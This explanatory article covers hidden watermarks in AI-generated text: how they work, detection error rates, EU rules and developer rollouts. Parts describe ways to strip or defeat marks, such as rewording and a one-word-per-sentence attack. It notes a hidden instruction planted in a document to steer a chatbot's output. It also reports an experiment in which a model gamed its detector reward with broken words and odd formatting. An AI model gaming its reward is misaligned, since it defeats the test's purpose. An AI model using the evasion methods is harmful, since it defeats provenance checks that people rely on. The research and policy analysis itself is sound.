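# Hidden marks that identify AI-generated text: how they work, who can detect them and how they can be checked

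## What a hidden mark in AI-generated text is

A hidden mark, or watermark, is a pattern that an AI developer puts into its model's text during generation. Readers do not notice the pattern, but a program can detect it and report that the text probably came from that developer's model. The pattern is in which words the model picked, or in how many, and adds no symbols to the text.

Google marks the text of its Gemini models and Anthropic marks the text of Claude. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would do the same for ChatGPT in the European Union, where the law now requires developers to make generated text identifiable by machine. Mistral, a French developer, published its own design that December. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes both marking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

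### How a language model writes

Most marks use the randomness in how language models write. A model such as Claude or ChatGPT produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words.

In the recorded lecture *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka describes a single step of this process. Software converts the text so far into numbers and passes them to the model, which returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A vocabulary can hold about 250,000 tokens. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Each probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of the score, so a token that scores three points above another is about twenty times as likely to be chosen. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It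 adds the token to the end of the text and repeats the process for the next one.

The software could always take the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Developers mostly avoid this because the model would then tend to give the same reply to the same prompt. Some limit the draw to the highest-scoring tokens, for instance the top hundred, to keep out nonsense.

The random draw matters more for some words than for others. In Raschka's illustration, a model continuing "The weather today is cold and" gives "gray" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%. All four words fit, and chance decides which one appears. For "The capital of Germany is", Raschka drew 10,000 tokens from an example distribution and got "Berlin" 9,997 times. The other three draws were word fragments, whose probabilities Raschka had exaggerated to make the illustration more interesting.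 A real model would probably have produced "Berlin" all 10,000 times.

Entropy puts a number on this difference. It measures how open the model's choice of the next token is. For tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

When only one token is possible, the entropy is zero. Two equally likely tokens give one bit, and four give two bits. The weather sentence gives about 1.65 bits. If the probabilities are estimated from Raschka's 10,000 draws, the sentence about Germany gives about 0.004 bits.

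A mark in the choice of words needs entropy, meaning that more than one word could plausibly come next. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton that breaks off after "Principia". Only "Mathematica" is right, so no choice is left that could carry the mark. The same is true of the answer to a sum and of much program code, where a different term would be wrong or would break the program.

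Ordinary prose allows more choice of words. Raschka wrote a short paragraph about the weather with seven places where either of two words would fit: a "light" or a "gentle" breeze, a "cup" or a "mug" of tea. That makes 2⁷, or 128, versions, all of which read naturally. The software normally picks one by chance, but when it adds a mark, it picks one that tends to fit a rule.

### The parts of a mark

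Every mark has a rule, a generator that obeys the rule and a detector that tests for it. Most also have a key.

Marked text follows a rule that unmarked text does not. *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (Goedecke, 2026) gives a toy example in which every fifth letter is an "e". Hardly anyone would write such a text by accident, so the rule is easy to test for. But applying it naively fills the text with typos, and a model that plans its wording around the rule has less effort left for the user's question.

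Another weakness of the fifth-letter rule is that anyone who learns it can find and imitate the mark. A key, which is a secret number that fixes the pattern, guards against this. A keyed function turns the key and some of the preceding text into numbers that look random to anyone without the key.

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* illustrates the idea with coin tosses. Someone feeds a secret number into such a function, gets a stream of whole numbers, and writes heads for each even number and tails for each odd one. The result looks like fair coin tosses, with heads about half the time. But anyone who has the secret number can reproduce the stream and compare it with the recorded tosses. A fair coin would match a given run of 12 tosses with a probability of 2⁻¹², or about one in 4,000, so a match of that length is hard to attribute to luck.

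Text can work the same way. The software still draws each token, but the number that settles the draw comes from the keyed function instead of an ordinary random number generator. In Raschka's account of Claude, the inputs are the key and the four preceding words. Those words remain in the finished text, so a suitably designed detector can recompute the numbers without the prompt or running the model, and the test takes little compute. Because the preceding words keep changing, the mark does not favour one word throughout. As Anthropic points out, "overcast" may come up in one sentence and "grey" in the next.

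In a design like this, the generator is the step that draws tokens, and the model needs no retraining. But customers who build on a model sometimes turn off the randomness so that the software always takes the most likely token, and Goedecke notes that this leaves no draw to steer. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older Claude models may not carry the mark reliably when customers change certain sampling settings.

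Marking is easier to avoid when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who runs a copy can delete the marking step from the code. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes an alternative for such models, which is to alter the weights themselves so that the output carries a statistical trace whatever code runs the model. This signal is weaker, so detecting it takes longer texts, and further training can remove it.

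The detector scores how well a text fits the rule and reports a mark if the score is above a threshold.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive occurs when a detector reports a mark in unmarked text, and a false negative occurs when it misses a mark that is there. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts in which the detector reports a mark. The detection rate is the share of marked texts in which it finds the mark.

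A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. A program that reported a mark in every text would have a detection rate of 100%, but its false positive rate would also be 100%. Raising the detection threshold reduces false positives but also makes the detector miss more marked texts. Researchers therefore fix the false positive rate and then measure how many marked texts the detector catches.

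Studies most often fix the false positive rate at 1%, according to Puccetti. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 100 of 10,000 unmarked essays. A company with heavy traffic may want fewer than one false positive in a million. In *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, Rijo (2026) reports that OpenAI's detector, with a target false positive rate of 1%, found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. Mistral reports 91–95% detection for 256-token outputs at a stricter target of 0.1%. Because the targets and the texts both differed, these figures don't show which system is better.

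### Other ways to trace a text

It is easy to confuse hidden marks with four other techniques, all of which have their own strengths.

Style detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero look for unintended traces of AI writing. Anthropic mentions one example, AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly". Some detectors learn from large collections of human and AI writing. Others measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Style detectors need no cooperation from the developer and can be tried on text from any model, marked or not. However, they can mistake human writing for AI writing, because people sometimes write in a similar style.

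In a related method, Anthropic would run its own models over a text and measure how closely their predictions match it. Goedecke argues that this would wrongly flag more human writing than a mark would, because far more texts resemble something Claude might have written than fit a mark. Running every model over every submitted text would also cost too much.

Signed file metadata is a label attached to a file. Under C2PA, an industry standard, the software that makes a file adds the label. It can record which tool created the file and when, as OpenAI explains on a help page. It also contains a short code computed from the exact content, and a digital signature that nobody can forge without the signer's private key. A valid label is therefore much stronger evidence than a statistical score. But a chat reply is usually plain text with no file to hold a label, and text copied out of a PDF loses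 the PDF's label.

Logs are the developer's copies of what its models have written. To check a passage, the developer searches the logs for sufficiently similar text. This works without changing the text, but the developer has to store every user's output, and Puccetti argues that this would prevent users from exercising their right to erasure under EU data protection law.

The last technique hides invisible or look-alike characters in the text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes several spaces of slightly different widths and some characters with no width at all. A program could swap every third ordinary space for one of these variants, and few readers would notice. Goedecke found odd spaces in text pasted from ChatGPT and suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic have both used tricks of this kind, though OpenAI attributed the spaces to a quirk of the model. Goedecke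 also reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a time varied an apostrophe to tag suspicious requests from Chinese users. Both companies say that their current text marks add no special or hidden characters. Such characters are easy to remove with a find-and-replace, which leaves the words unchanged.

### Two families of rule

There are two kinds of hidden mark. A counting rule depends only on the number of words, sentences or letters. For example, the number of words in each sentence might follow a set pattern. Keyed word choice uses a secret key to influence which of the likely words the model picks. The marks from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all use keyed word choice.

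With either kind of rule, the value of the mark depends on who can detect it, whether it survives copying and editing, and how outsiders can check the developer's claims about it. Anthropic and OpenAI currently let only organisations and researchers they approve use their detectors. A pattern in the words survives copy and paste, but heavy editing, paraphrase or translation can leave too little of it to find. Outsiders have difficulty checking a developer's claims when the developer holds the key and ran the published tests itself.

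## Why developers mark text, and what EU law requires

EU law has required AI developers to mark generated text since August 2026. Google was already marking text by then. OpenAI had built a marking tool years earlier but decided not to release it, and its reasons still come up in the debate over the law.

### The case for marking

Language models can write in bulk at very little cost, and readers have difficulty telling their text from human writing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary set of commitments for developers, lists misinformation, manipulation at scale, fraud and impersonation among the risks. A mark helps most when someone has posted a lot of generated text without rewording it. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) argues that information about where content came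 from makes disinformation campaigns easier to detect. An investigator who suspects that 200 accounts belong to one operation could test their posts for the same developer's mark. But the mark does not identify the user, so a match across the accounts would suggest a shared tool, not necessarily a shared author.

Universities struggle to spot AI-written exam answers. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, cites an experiment in which University of Reading researchers submitted fully AI-written answers to real exams, and 94% of them escaped detection. A university with access to a detector could check answers for a mark and catch students who had pasted in a chatbot's reply, unless they had used a model that doesn't mark its text.

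A journal could also test its peer reviewers' reports, which often run to several hundred words, for hidden marks. Online shops would benefit less, because many product reviews are only a few sentences long and the Code of Practice exempts very short text.

Developers can also use marks to filter their training data. They train new models on text collected from the web, which now includes a great deal of model output, so newer models can pick up the errors and verbal habits of older ones. A developer could run its detector over the collected pages and leave out those that carry its mark. This would miss heavily edited text, and it would also miss text from other developers' models unless they shared their detectors.

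Finally, a mark gives evidence that does not depend on guessing from style. The secret key is unrelated to how people write, so a well-designed mark detector should be no more likely to flag someone who writes plain, predictable English than anyone else. This matters most for people whose style already attracts suspicion, including many who write in a second language.

### The case against marking

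The main objection also concerns people who write in a second language. Bologa describes an analyst who is not a native English speaker and who spends a week researching a subject, builds the argument, checks the evidence and then asks a model to make the prose sound natural. The model may end up choosing every word, so a detector would probably find the mark, and an employer could wrongly conclude that the analyst had not done the work.

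Many people are in that position. Bologa cites a British Council estimate that for every native speaker of English, about four others have learned it as an additional language. In a Carnegie Mellon study of graduate students, also cited by CEPA, AI cut average writing time by 65% and improved the quality of the writing, and students with English as a second language gained more. The writers who benefit most from AI may therefore face the most suspicion. Even famous writers can face criticism for admitting to AI use. The Nobel Prize-winning novelist Olga Tokarczuk faced a backlash after mentioning that she had asked a chatbot to help develop an idea, and later clarified that she had used it only for research.

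Supporters of marking can reply that the harm comes from reading too much into a result. A mark is evidence that a model chose many of the words, so the analyst can agree that it did and produce notes and drafts to show who did the research. Without marks, suspicious employers would fall back on style detectors or their own hunches, which can also lead them to accuse people who never used AI.

This is a good reply as long as the people running the test understand what a mark means. The Code of Practice includes media and educational organisations among those who should get access to detectors, and someone could lose a degree or a job if these organisations read a result carelessly. The title of Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) compares the mark to a badge of shame.

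Another objection is that marks mainly affect honest users. Someone who uses ChatGPT openly and pastes in its text unchanged passes on the mark, but someone who wants to hide their use of AI can switch to an unmarked model or run an open one with the marking step deleted. Switching is also a commercial risk for developers, since the first company to mark its text gives some customers a reason to leave.

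A legal duty that covers every developer addresses much of the commercial worry, at least within the EU. It does little to stop determined cheats, who need only one unmarked model. Marks probably still have some value, because they can catch the many people who pass off AI text as their own and take no precautions. This is a better argument for using marks to estimate how much AI text is in circulation than for using them to punish individuals, because the people caught would be the careless ones, not the worst offenders.

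Some users fear that marks make the writing worse. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a model that follows a secret key will sometimes pick the less precise one. The firm is describing a design that sorts the possible next words into two groups and favours one of them. Anthropic says its own mark works differently, with the key replacing the random number that would otherwise decide which word the model picks.

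The available tests support the developers' view that marking does not reduce quality. Google compared users' ratings of almost 20 million Gemini responses and found that marked answers did as well as unmarked ones. Anthropic also cites a controlled study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject the claim that marking degrades AI writing. User ratings might miss a small loss of precision, for example in a contract, but these tests found no evidence of one.

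### The tool OpenAI did not release

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, joined OpenAI in 2022 and proposed a way to mark text there. His method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and uses a secret key to supply the randomness in the choice of words. Anthropic traces the method it now uses, a version of Google's, to this idea.

OpenAI built a working tool of this kind but never released it to the public. The tool is different from OpenAI's AI text classifier, which judged whether unmarked text looked machine-written. Information Age reports that OpenAI shelved the classifier in 2023.

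In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's tool for marking ChatGPT's text had been ready for about a year and that staff had argued over whether to release it. According to internal documents seen by the newspaper, the tool was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. But in a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use the product less if OpenAI marked its text and a rival did not. The newsletter God of Prompt lists false positives and competitive risk as the reported reasons for the delay. OpenAI said publicly at the time that people could get round the mark by translating the text or rewording it with another model. It also worried that marking might stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers.

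The 99.9% figure is hard to interpret without a false positive rate and a text length. It is much higher than the 80% that OpenAI published in 2026 for 200-token passages, but those passages are short, and the two figures may describe different versions of the technology.

The survey also has limits. People who say they would use a product less do not always do so, and the question assumed that a rival would leave its text unmarked. That was realistic in 2024, but it became much less realistic in the EU once the law applied to all developers serving the EU. It still holds in most of the world. OpenAI later chose to mark ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU, which is consistent with this difference, although the company says its reason is that it wants to learn from real-world use first.

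### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act applies to providers, meaning companies that offer AI systems generating text, images, audio or video. They must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The provision does not name a technique or set a minimum detection rate. It says that the provider's technical solution must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. The European Commission's Code of Practice explains what these words mean in practice:

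- A solution is effective if people can get a detection result and understand it.
- It is reliable if the detector accurately separates the provider's output from other content, across different lengths and subjects.
- It is robust if detection still works after ordinary changes, such as swapped words or paraphrase, and after deliberate attacks.
- It is interoperable if people can detect AI content whichever provider's marking technique it carries.

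All four requirements apply only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral all warn that rewording and translation weaken their text marks, so without that qualification probably none of the marks would count as robust.

The duty does not cover AI systems that only assist with standard editing or that do not substantially alter the user's input. In a press release on its guidelines to Article 50, the European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or preventing crime are also exempt.

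This exception is hard to build into a chatbot, because the same model corrects commas for one user and writes a whole essay for another. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude's mark also appears in proofread text, which the Act exempts. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press office that writes its own releases and has Claude tidy them up.

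Anthropic replies that a proofread text contains few words that Claude chose, perhaps too few for the mark to be detectable. That is reasonable for light corrections, but not for translation. If someone drafts in Polish and asks Claude for an English version, Claude chooses every word, so the translation carries the full mark.

Article 50(4) separately requires people and organisations that use AI systems to visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text needs no such label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore print a fully AI-written article without a visible label after an editor had checked it, while the hidden mark remained in the words.

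The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission says systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Providers that fail to comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

### What the Code of Practice adds

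Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission notes that a company that chooses another route has to show that its own measures are good enough, and that different national authorities may each assess them. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Mistral has also signed the part for providers.

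For files, including text inside a PDF or a Word document, the Code calls for both signed metadata and a hidden mark in the content itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the hidden mark. Signatories must apply this mark to any plain text longer than 200 tokens, even though marks are less reliable in fairly short texts. They may also keep logs of what their models wrote, but logs alone do not meet the requirement.

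The Code encourages model suppliers to build the mark into the way their models generate text. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model can then rely on the supplier's mark, but remains legally responsible for its own product.

Signatories must also forbid users from removing metadata marks. The clause mentions only metadata, although ArentFox Schiff describes it as a ban on removing the watermark. It does not cover a user who rewrites a paragraph of Claude's text and weakens the hidden mark. Signatories may not sell or promote tools designed to circumvent the marks.

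Signatories must provide a detector for every mark they use, free of charge in nearly all cases. A signatory with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if its detector is expensive to run, but it may never charge regulators, journalists, researchers or civil society organisations. The service must delete submitted text immediately after checking it. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still detect text that the company marked earlier.

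For plain text, signatories to the Code may limit the detector to verified experts until more reliable methods exist, which has disappointed some supporters of marking. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

Someone holding an unfamiliar text also does not know whose detector to try, so signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They could agree on a standard way to pass a query to the right detector, run a shared detector, or put a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. A signpost looks difficult for plain text, because it would have to be a second pattern in the same words, and the Code requires that it not weaken the first.

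### How far each developer had got by December 2026

Google was first, testing its method, SynthID-Text, on part of Gemini's traffic and publishing the results in *Nature* in 2024. InfoQ (2026) reports that the mark is part of Gemini's production systems and that Google has released its text-marking code for other developers to use. According to Information Age, Google marks most of the text its AI generates. Google's marking attracted fairly little attention. Techdirt says many people were upset by Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 even though Google already appeared to be doing something similar.

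Anthropic has gone furthest in making the mark unavoidable. Claude models launched since 2 August 2026 have carried it from launch in every product and country, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users cannot turn it off. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region.

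The deadline for older models was December. By the start of that month, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models as having text marks, including some released well before the law applied.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) records that the company added hidden marks to images in May and to audio in July, and announced them for text on 5 October. The text mark is for eligible users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, on all plans in the EU. Business customers who use the API, which connects OpenAI's models to other companies' software, can turn the mark on for some models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. Rijo adds that OpenAI was preparing marks for models offered through cloud partners and planned to release the technology as open source. OpenAI gave the timing of the EU rollout only as "the coming weeks", so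 we cannot tell from its announcement whether every eligible user had marked text by the December deadline.

Mistral announced its mark on 2 December, the last day of the transition period. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* states that marking is on by default in Vibe, the company's app, and off by default for customers who use the API or Studio, its platform for developers. Williams's *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* (2026) reports that those customers can enable marking for a single request or a whole organisation, and that marking in Vibe also covers other companies' models. Mistral does not mark source code, transcriptions or text that it has read from scanned pages. KIberblick's *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (2026) explains that Mistral leaves source code unmarked on the basis of the Commission's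 guidelines, which exempt code from the duty.

The most important difference is probably how developers treat their business customers. A company that builds a writing app on Claude gets marked text whether it wants it or not. If it builds the same app on a model from OpenAI or Mistral, it has to decide whether the law applies and, if so, turn the mark on. A company with no customers in the EU has little reason to do that, so a lot of text from these models is likely to stay unmarked. Anthropic's approach leaves less text unmarked, but it also marks text for people in countries where no law requires it.

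### Rules outside the EU

US federal law does not require AI-generated content to be marked. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer detection tools and to embed information about origin in generated images, video and audio, but CEPA notes that it does not cover text. South Korea requires clear labels on deepfakes and lets providers choose how to disclose other AI-generated material, for example with a watermark or a pop-up notice.

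China's rules do cover text, and they require both a visible label and a hidden one. The hidden label goes in the file's metadata, where it can name the provider directly, but metadata is lost when someone copies the text.

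## Rules that count words, sentences or letters

A counting rule might require sentences to follow a pattern of odd and even word counts, or each paragraph to have a set number of sentences. Related rules apply to letters, such as the first letters of successive sentences.

No AI developer is known to mark text this way. There also seems to be no published scheme that controls how many words a model puts in a sentence or how many sentences it puts in a paragraph, so the odd-or-even example below is an illustration. *Word length based zero-watermarking algorithm for tamper detection in text documents* (2010) computes a pattern from a finished document to reveal later tampering, without adding anything to the text. *Words Are Not Enough* (Topkara, Topkara and Atallah, 2006) is closer to such a scheme. It proposes marking existing documents by rewriting sentences, and lists the number of prepositions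 in a sentence among the features that could carry the mark.

Researchers have shown little interest since then, likely because, as Puccetti notes, methods that use a model's word probabilities consistently outperform the older rule-based ones. But researchers have tested several methods similar to counting rules, and the results suggest how well an actual counting rule would work.

### Fixed and keyed rules

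The simplest rules are fixed, for example that every sentence has an even number of words or that every fifth letter is an "e". Such rules are easy to imitate once someone notices them. Anyone who counts the words can find the even-number rule from a single marked text, because only about one in a million texts of twenty sentences would follow it by chance.

A keyed rule uses the secret key to produce a pattern such as even, odd, odd, even, odd. Each entry is one bit, either odd or even, and applies to one sentence. A single marked text therefore mixes odd and even sentences, as ordinary prose does.

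The key also makes false positives easier to predict. Under the fixed rule, their rate depends on the writer's habits. If half of someone's sentences are even, at least 17 out of 20 will be even about 0.13% of the time. If 60% are even, this rises to 1.6%. Under a keyed rule, each sentence has a 50% chance of matching the pattern whatever the writer's habits, because the pattern is random.

Someone without the key can still work out a keyed pattern if every text starts at the same point in it. If they collected ten marked texts, they would find that the first sentences were all odd or all even, which happens by chance once in 512 times. They could then recover the rest of the pattern by comparing the second sentences, the third sentences and so on. The developer could start each text at a different point in the pattern, but the detector would then have to try many starting points, and each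 attempt makes a false match in unmarked text more likely.

### Getting a model to follow the rule

One method is to redraw each sentence until its word count fits the pattern. The software counts the words in the model's sentence, and if the count does not fit, the model writes another. For example, if the pattern calls for an even number of words, the software rejects "The wind dropped before noon", which has five, and accepts "The wind had dropped before noon", which has six.

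If half of all drafts follow the rule, the software needs two drafts per sentence on average, or about 40 for a text of 20 sentences. With a limit of five drafts per sentence, about one sentence in 32 would still break the rule. The user would also have to wait for each sentence to pass before seeing it.

Redrawing only works if the drafts differ, so low entropy is a problem for counting rules too. A quotation, for example, has to keep its wording.

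Redrawing can also make some sentences more likely than they were. Suppose 60% of the model's drafts at some point are even. Half of all keys require an even sentence there so, averaged over keys, an even sentence that had probability P now has probability ½ × P/0.6, or about 0.83P. An odd sentence's probability rises from P to ½ × P/0.4, or 1.25P. If the drafts are split equally between even and odd, both factors are one and the rule does not change any sentence's average probability.

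The other method is to tell the model the rule in the prompt. Nobody seems to have measured how well models follow an odd-or-even instruction, but *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested similar instructions on 14 models. In one test, the prompt contained a secret string of 18 letters, and the model had to answer a question in sentences that began with those letters in order. In another, it had to favour words that began with any of 13 listed letters. Every model answered the same 500 questions. The table gives detection rates for six models at a false positive rate of 1%.

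| Model | Letters that begin sentences | Letters that begin words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 55.1% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.5% | 3.6% |

Nearly all the larger models could write the acrostic with little loss of quality. Another model, acting as judge, gave Gemini's acrostic answers 4.92 out of 5. The rule about words lowered quality more. Gemini followed it so strictly that its score fell to 3.94, and its text became far less predictable to other language models, which usually means less natural. This makes sense because an acrostic restricts only one word per sentence, while the rule about words restricts nearly all of them. Newer models may do better at both.

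An odd-or-even rule would let the model choose every word freely, as an acrostic does for most words. But the model would have to keep count until the end of the sentence, so good results on acrostics may not carry over to this rule.

*SemTrace* (2026) points out that the owner of a document can get a model to mark its output without changing the model, by hiding the instruction in the document itself. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot would then get back a marked review. Liu and colleagues report that ICML, a machine learning conference, used a related method in 2026 and identified 795 reviews as AI-generated, about 1% of the total.

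### A worked example with 20 sentences

Suppose a text has 20 sentences and the detector compares each with a keyed odd-or-even pattern. In unmarked text, each sentence matches with probability ½. The probability of at least k matches among n sentences is

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sentences out of n. For 17 or more matches out of 20, the top line is 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 1,351 and the bottom line is 1,048,576, which gives about 0.13%.

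| Matches out of 20 | Probability in unmarked text |
|---|---|
| 15 or more | 2.07% |
| 16 or more | 0.59% |
| 17 or more | 0.13% |
| 18 or more | 0.02% |
| all 20 | 0.0001% |

To keep the false positive rate at or below 1%, the detector would report a mark only if at least 16 sentences match, which allows for four misfits. A text with fewer than seven sentences is too short to test, because even six matches out of six occur by chance 1.6% of the time. In a text of seven to ten sentences, every sentence has to match. With ten sentences, for example, nine or more matches occur by chance 1.07% of the time, which is just over the limit.

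The shortest plain texts that need a mark under the EU Code of Practice have about 150 words, or ten sentences of 15 words each, so changing a single sentence could hide the mark. A rule about the number of sentences in each paragraph gives even fewer items to check. Twenty sentences might make only five paragraphs, and all five would match the rule by chance one time in 32.

If someone changes the length of ten sentences at random in the 20-sentence text, the ten untouched sentences still match and about five of the edited ones match by luck, so the expected score is 15. Unmarked text scores 15 or more about 2% of the time, which is too often for the 1% threshold. The detector would still find the mark if at least six of the edited sentences matched, which has a probability of 38%.

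A deliberate attacker could do better with less work, and without the key, by adding one word to every second sentence. The ten added words are certain to turn ten matches into mismatches, which leaves a score of ten, the average for unmarked text.

A finer rule would make the mark easier to detect after random edits. The pattern could set the remainder when a sentence's word count is divided by four, instead of whether the count is odd or even. Unmarked sentences would then match only a quarter of the time. After the same ten random edits, the expected score would be about 12.5, while unmarked text has less than a 0.1% chance of scoring 12 or more. But the software would need about four drafts per sentence instead of two, and still more if the rule used more possible remainders.

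### What counting makes easier

A counting rule does not require access to the model's word probabilities. A company that builds a product on another developer's model could count the words in each reply and ask for a new sentence when one broke the rule. This is an advantage for small firms, though they would pay for the discarded drafts.

People can also check the mark by hand. *Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?*, an online forum post, tries a letter rule on its own wording. A word that contains both an "a" and an "e" counts as marked if the "e" comes first. Of the 14 words with both letters, ten were marked. The other four, including "syllable" and "watermark", were too hard to replace.

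The writer estimates that 43% of such words would be marked in ordinary text and about 75% in deliberately marked text. Finding ten marked words out of 14 is then about ten times as likely if the text is deliberately marked. The count is easy to check by hand, but 14 words are not much evidence. Ordinary text would have ten or more marked words about 3% of the time, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would not report a mark.

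Anyone with a copy of the pattern can check 20 sentences against a keyed rule by hand in a few minutes. They can also write text that fits the pattern, so making the test public makes forgery easier.

Counting rules do not favour particular words either, so a specialist can use the right technical term each time, and nobody can find the mark by looking for overused words. Changing "big" to "large" or "begin" to "start" also leaves the mark intact because the number of words stays the same, whereas each swap removes some evidence from a mark based on word choice. Changing "use" to "make use of" adds two words, which preserves an odd-or-even rule but breaks the rule based on remainders after division by four. Someone who rewrites whole sentences will rarely keep to the original lengths.

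### What counts as a word or a sentence

Counting sounds exact, but programs disagree about what to count. Take this sentence:

*Dr. Lee's follow-up arrived at 3 p.m. on Monday.*

A program that splits text at spaces counts nine words in the sentence. One that also splits at hyphens counts ten, which changes the total from odd to even. A crude program might end a sentence at any full stop followed by a capital letter. It would find two sentences here, of one word and eight words.

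Headings, bullet points, web addresses and quotations cause similar trouble. Chinese and Japanese normally have no spaces between words, so the word count depends on the software that splits the text into words. If the generator and the detector use the same program, they will get the same count for the original text, but someone who counts by hand may get a different one. Copying the text into an email can change its line breaks, which matters for a rule about paragraphs.

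Topkara and colleagues wanted a mark that could be detected without the exact language software used to insert it. They looked for a statistical tendency across many sentences, so that a few disagreements between the two programs would not matter. A counting rule can tolerate some disagreement for the same reason, but only in long texts.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to write acrostics by rewarding it whenever the detector gave a high score. The model learned to break up words and add unnatural formatting so that the right letters appeared where the detector's software registered the start of a sentence. The detection rate reached 99.4%, even though the model had not learned to write natural acrostics. The researchers avoided this problem by first training the model on examples of the desired behaviour.

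They also found that chance matches are harder to predict for letters than for odd and even counts. They had used a list of the model's vocabulary to estimate how often words would begin with the favoured letters. But real prose uses some words much more than others, and in one set of unmarked texts the average score was about two standard deviations below the expected value. A developer would need to calibrate such a detector on real unmarked text.

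### Position or the previous sentence

A keyed rule needs a way to decide which entry in the pattern applies to each sentence. If it goes by position, so that the first sentence gets the first entry and the second sentence the second, then splitting or merging sentences early in the text misaligns all the sentences that follow. For example, if an editor splits the third of 20 sentences in two, the first two sentences still match, but each of the other 19 has only a 50% chance of matching. The expected score is 2 + 9.5 = 11.5 out of 21, only one more than the 10.5 expected from unmarked text. A fixed rule avoids this problem because every sentence has the same target.

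The alternative is to compute each entry from the key and the previous sentence, for instance from the number of words in that sentence. Splitting or adding a sentence then disturbs only the sentences next to it. A detector can also test an excerpt without knowing where in the text it came from.

However, changing the length of one sentence now affects two comparisons, its own and the next one. In the example with ten random edits, the expected score falls from 15 to 12.5. Unmarked text scores 13 or more about 13% of the time, so the mark would usually be lost. Sentence lengths also take few values, so if nearly all sentences have 5 to 40 words, an outsider has only 36 entries to work out. Using a sentence's position therefore works better when people change words within sentences, while using the previous sentence works better when they cut up and rearrange the text.

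Researchers have tested both choices in sentence-level marks, which use the meaning of a sentence instead of its length. Software represents each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers called an embedding, and sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. In SemStamp, the key and the previous sentence determine which regions of possible embeddings are allowed for the next sentence. The model generates new versions of that sentence until one falls in an allowed region. If someone later rewords the sentence, its meaning should stay roughly the same, so its embedding should stay in that region.

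Later tests found SemStamp less robust than Puccetti describes. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-3.5 reword 500 texts, which changed the number of sentences in most of them. In a separate test of SemStamp, rewording by GPT-3.5 cut the detection rate from 91% to 22%, at a false positive rate of 5%. Deleting a random 20% of the sentences cut the detection rate to about 50%.

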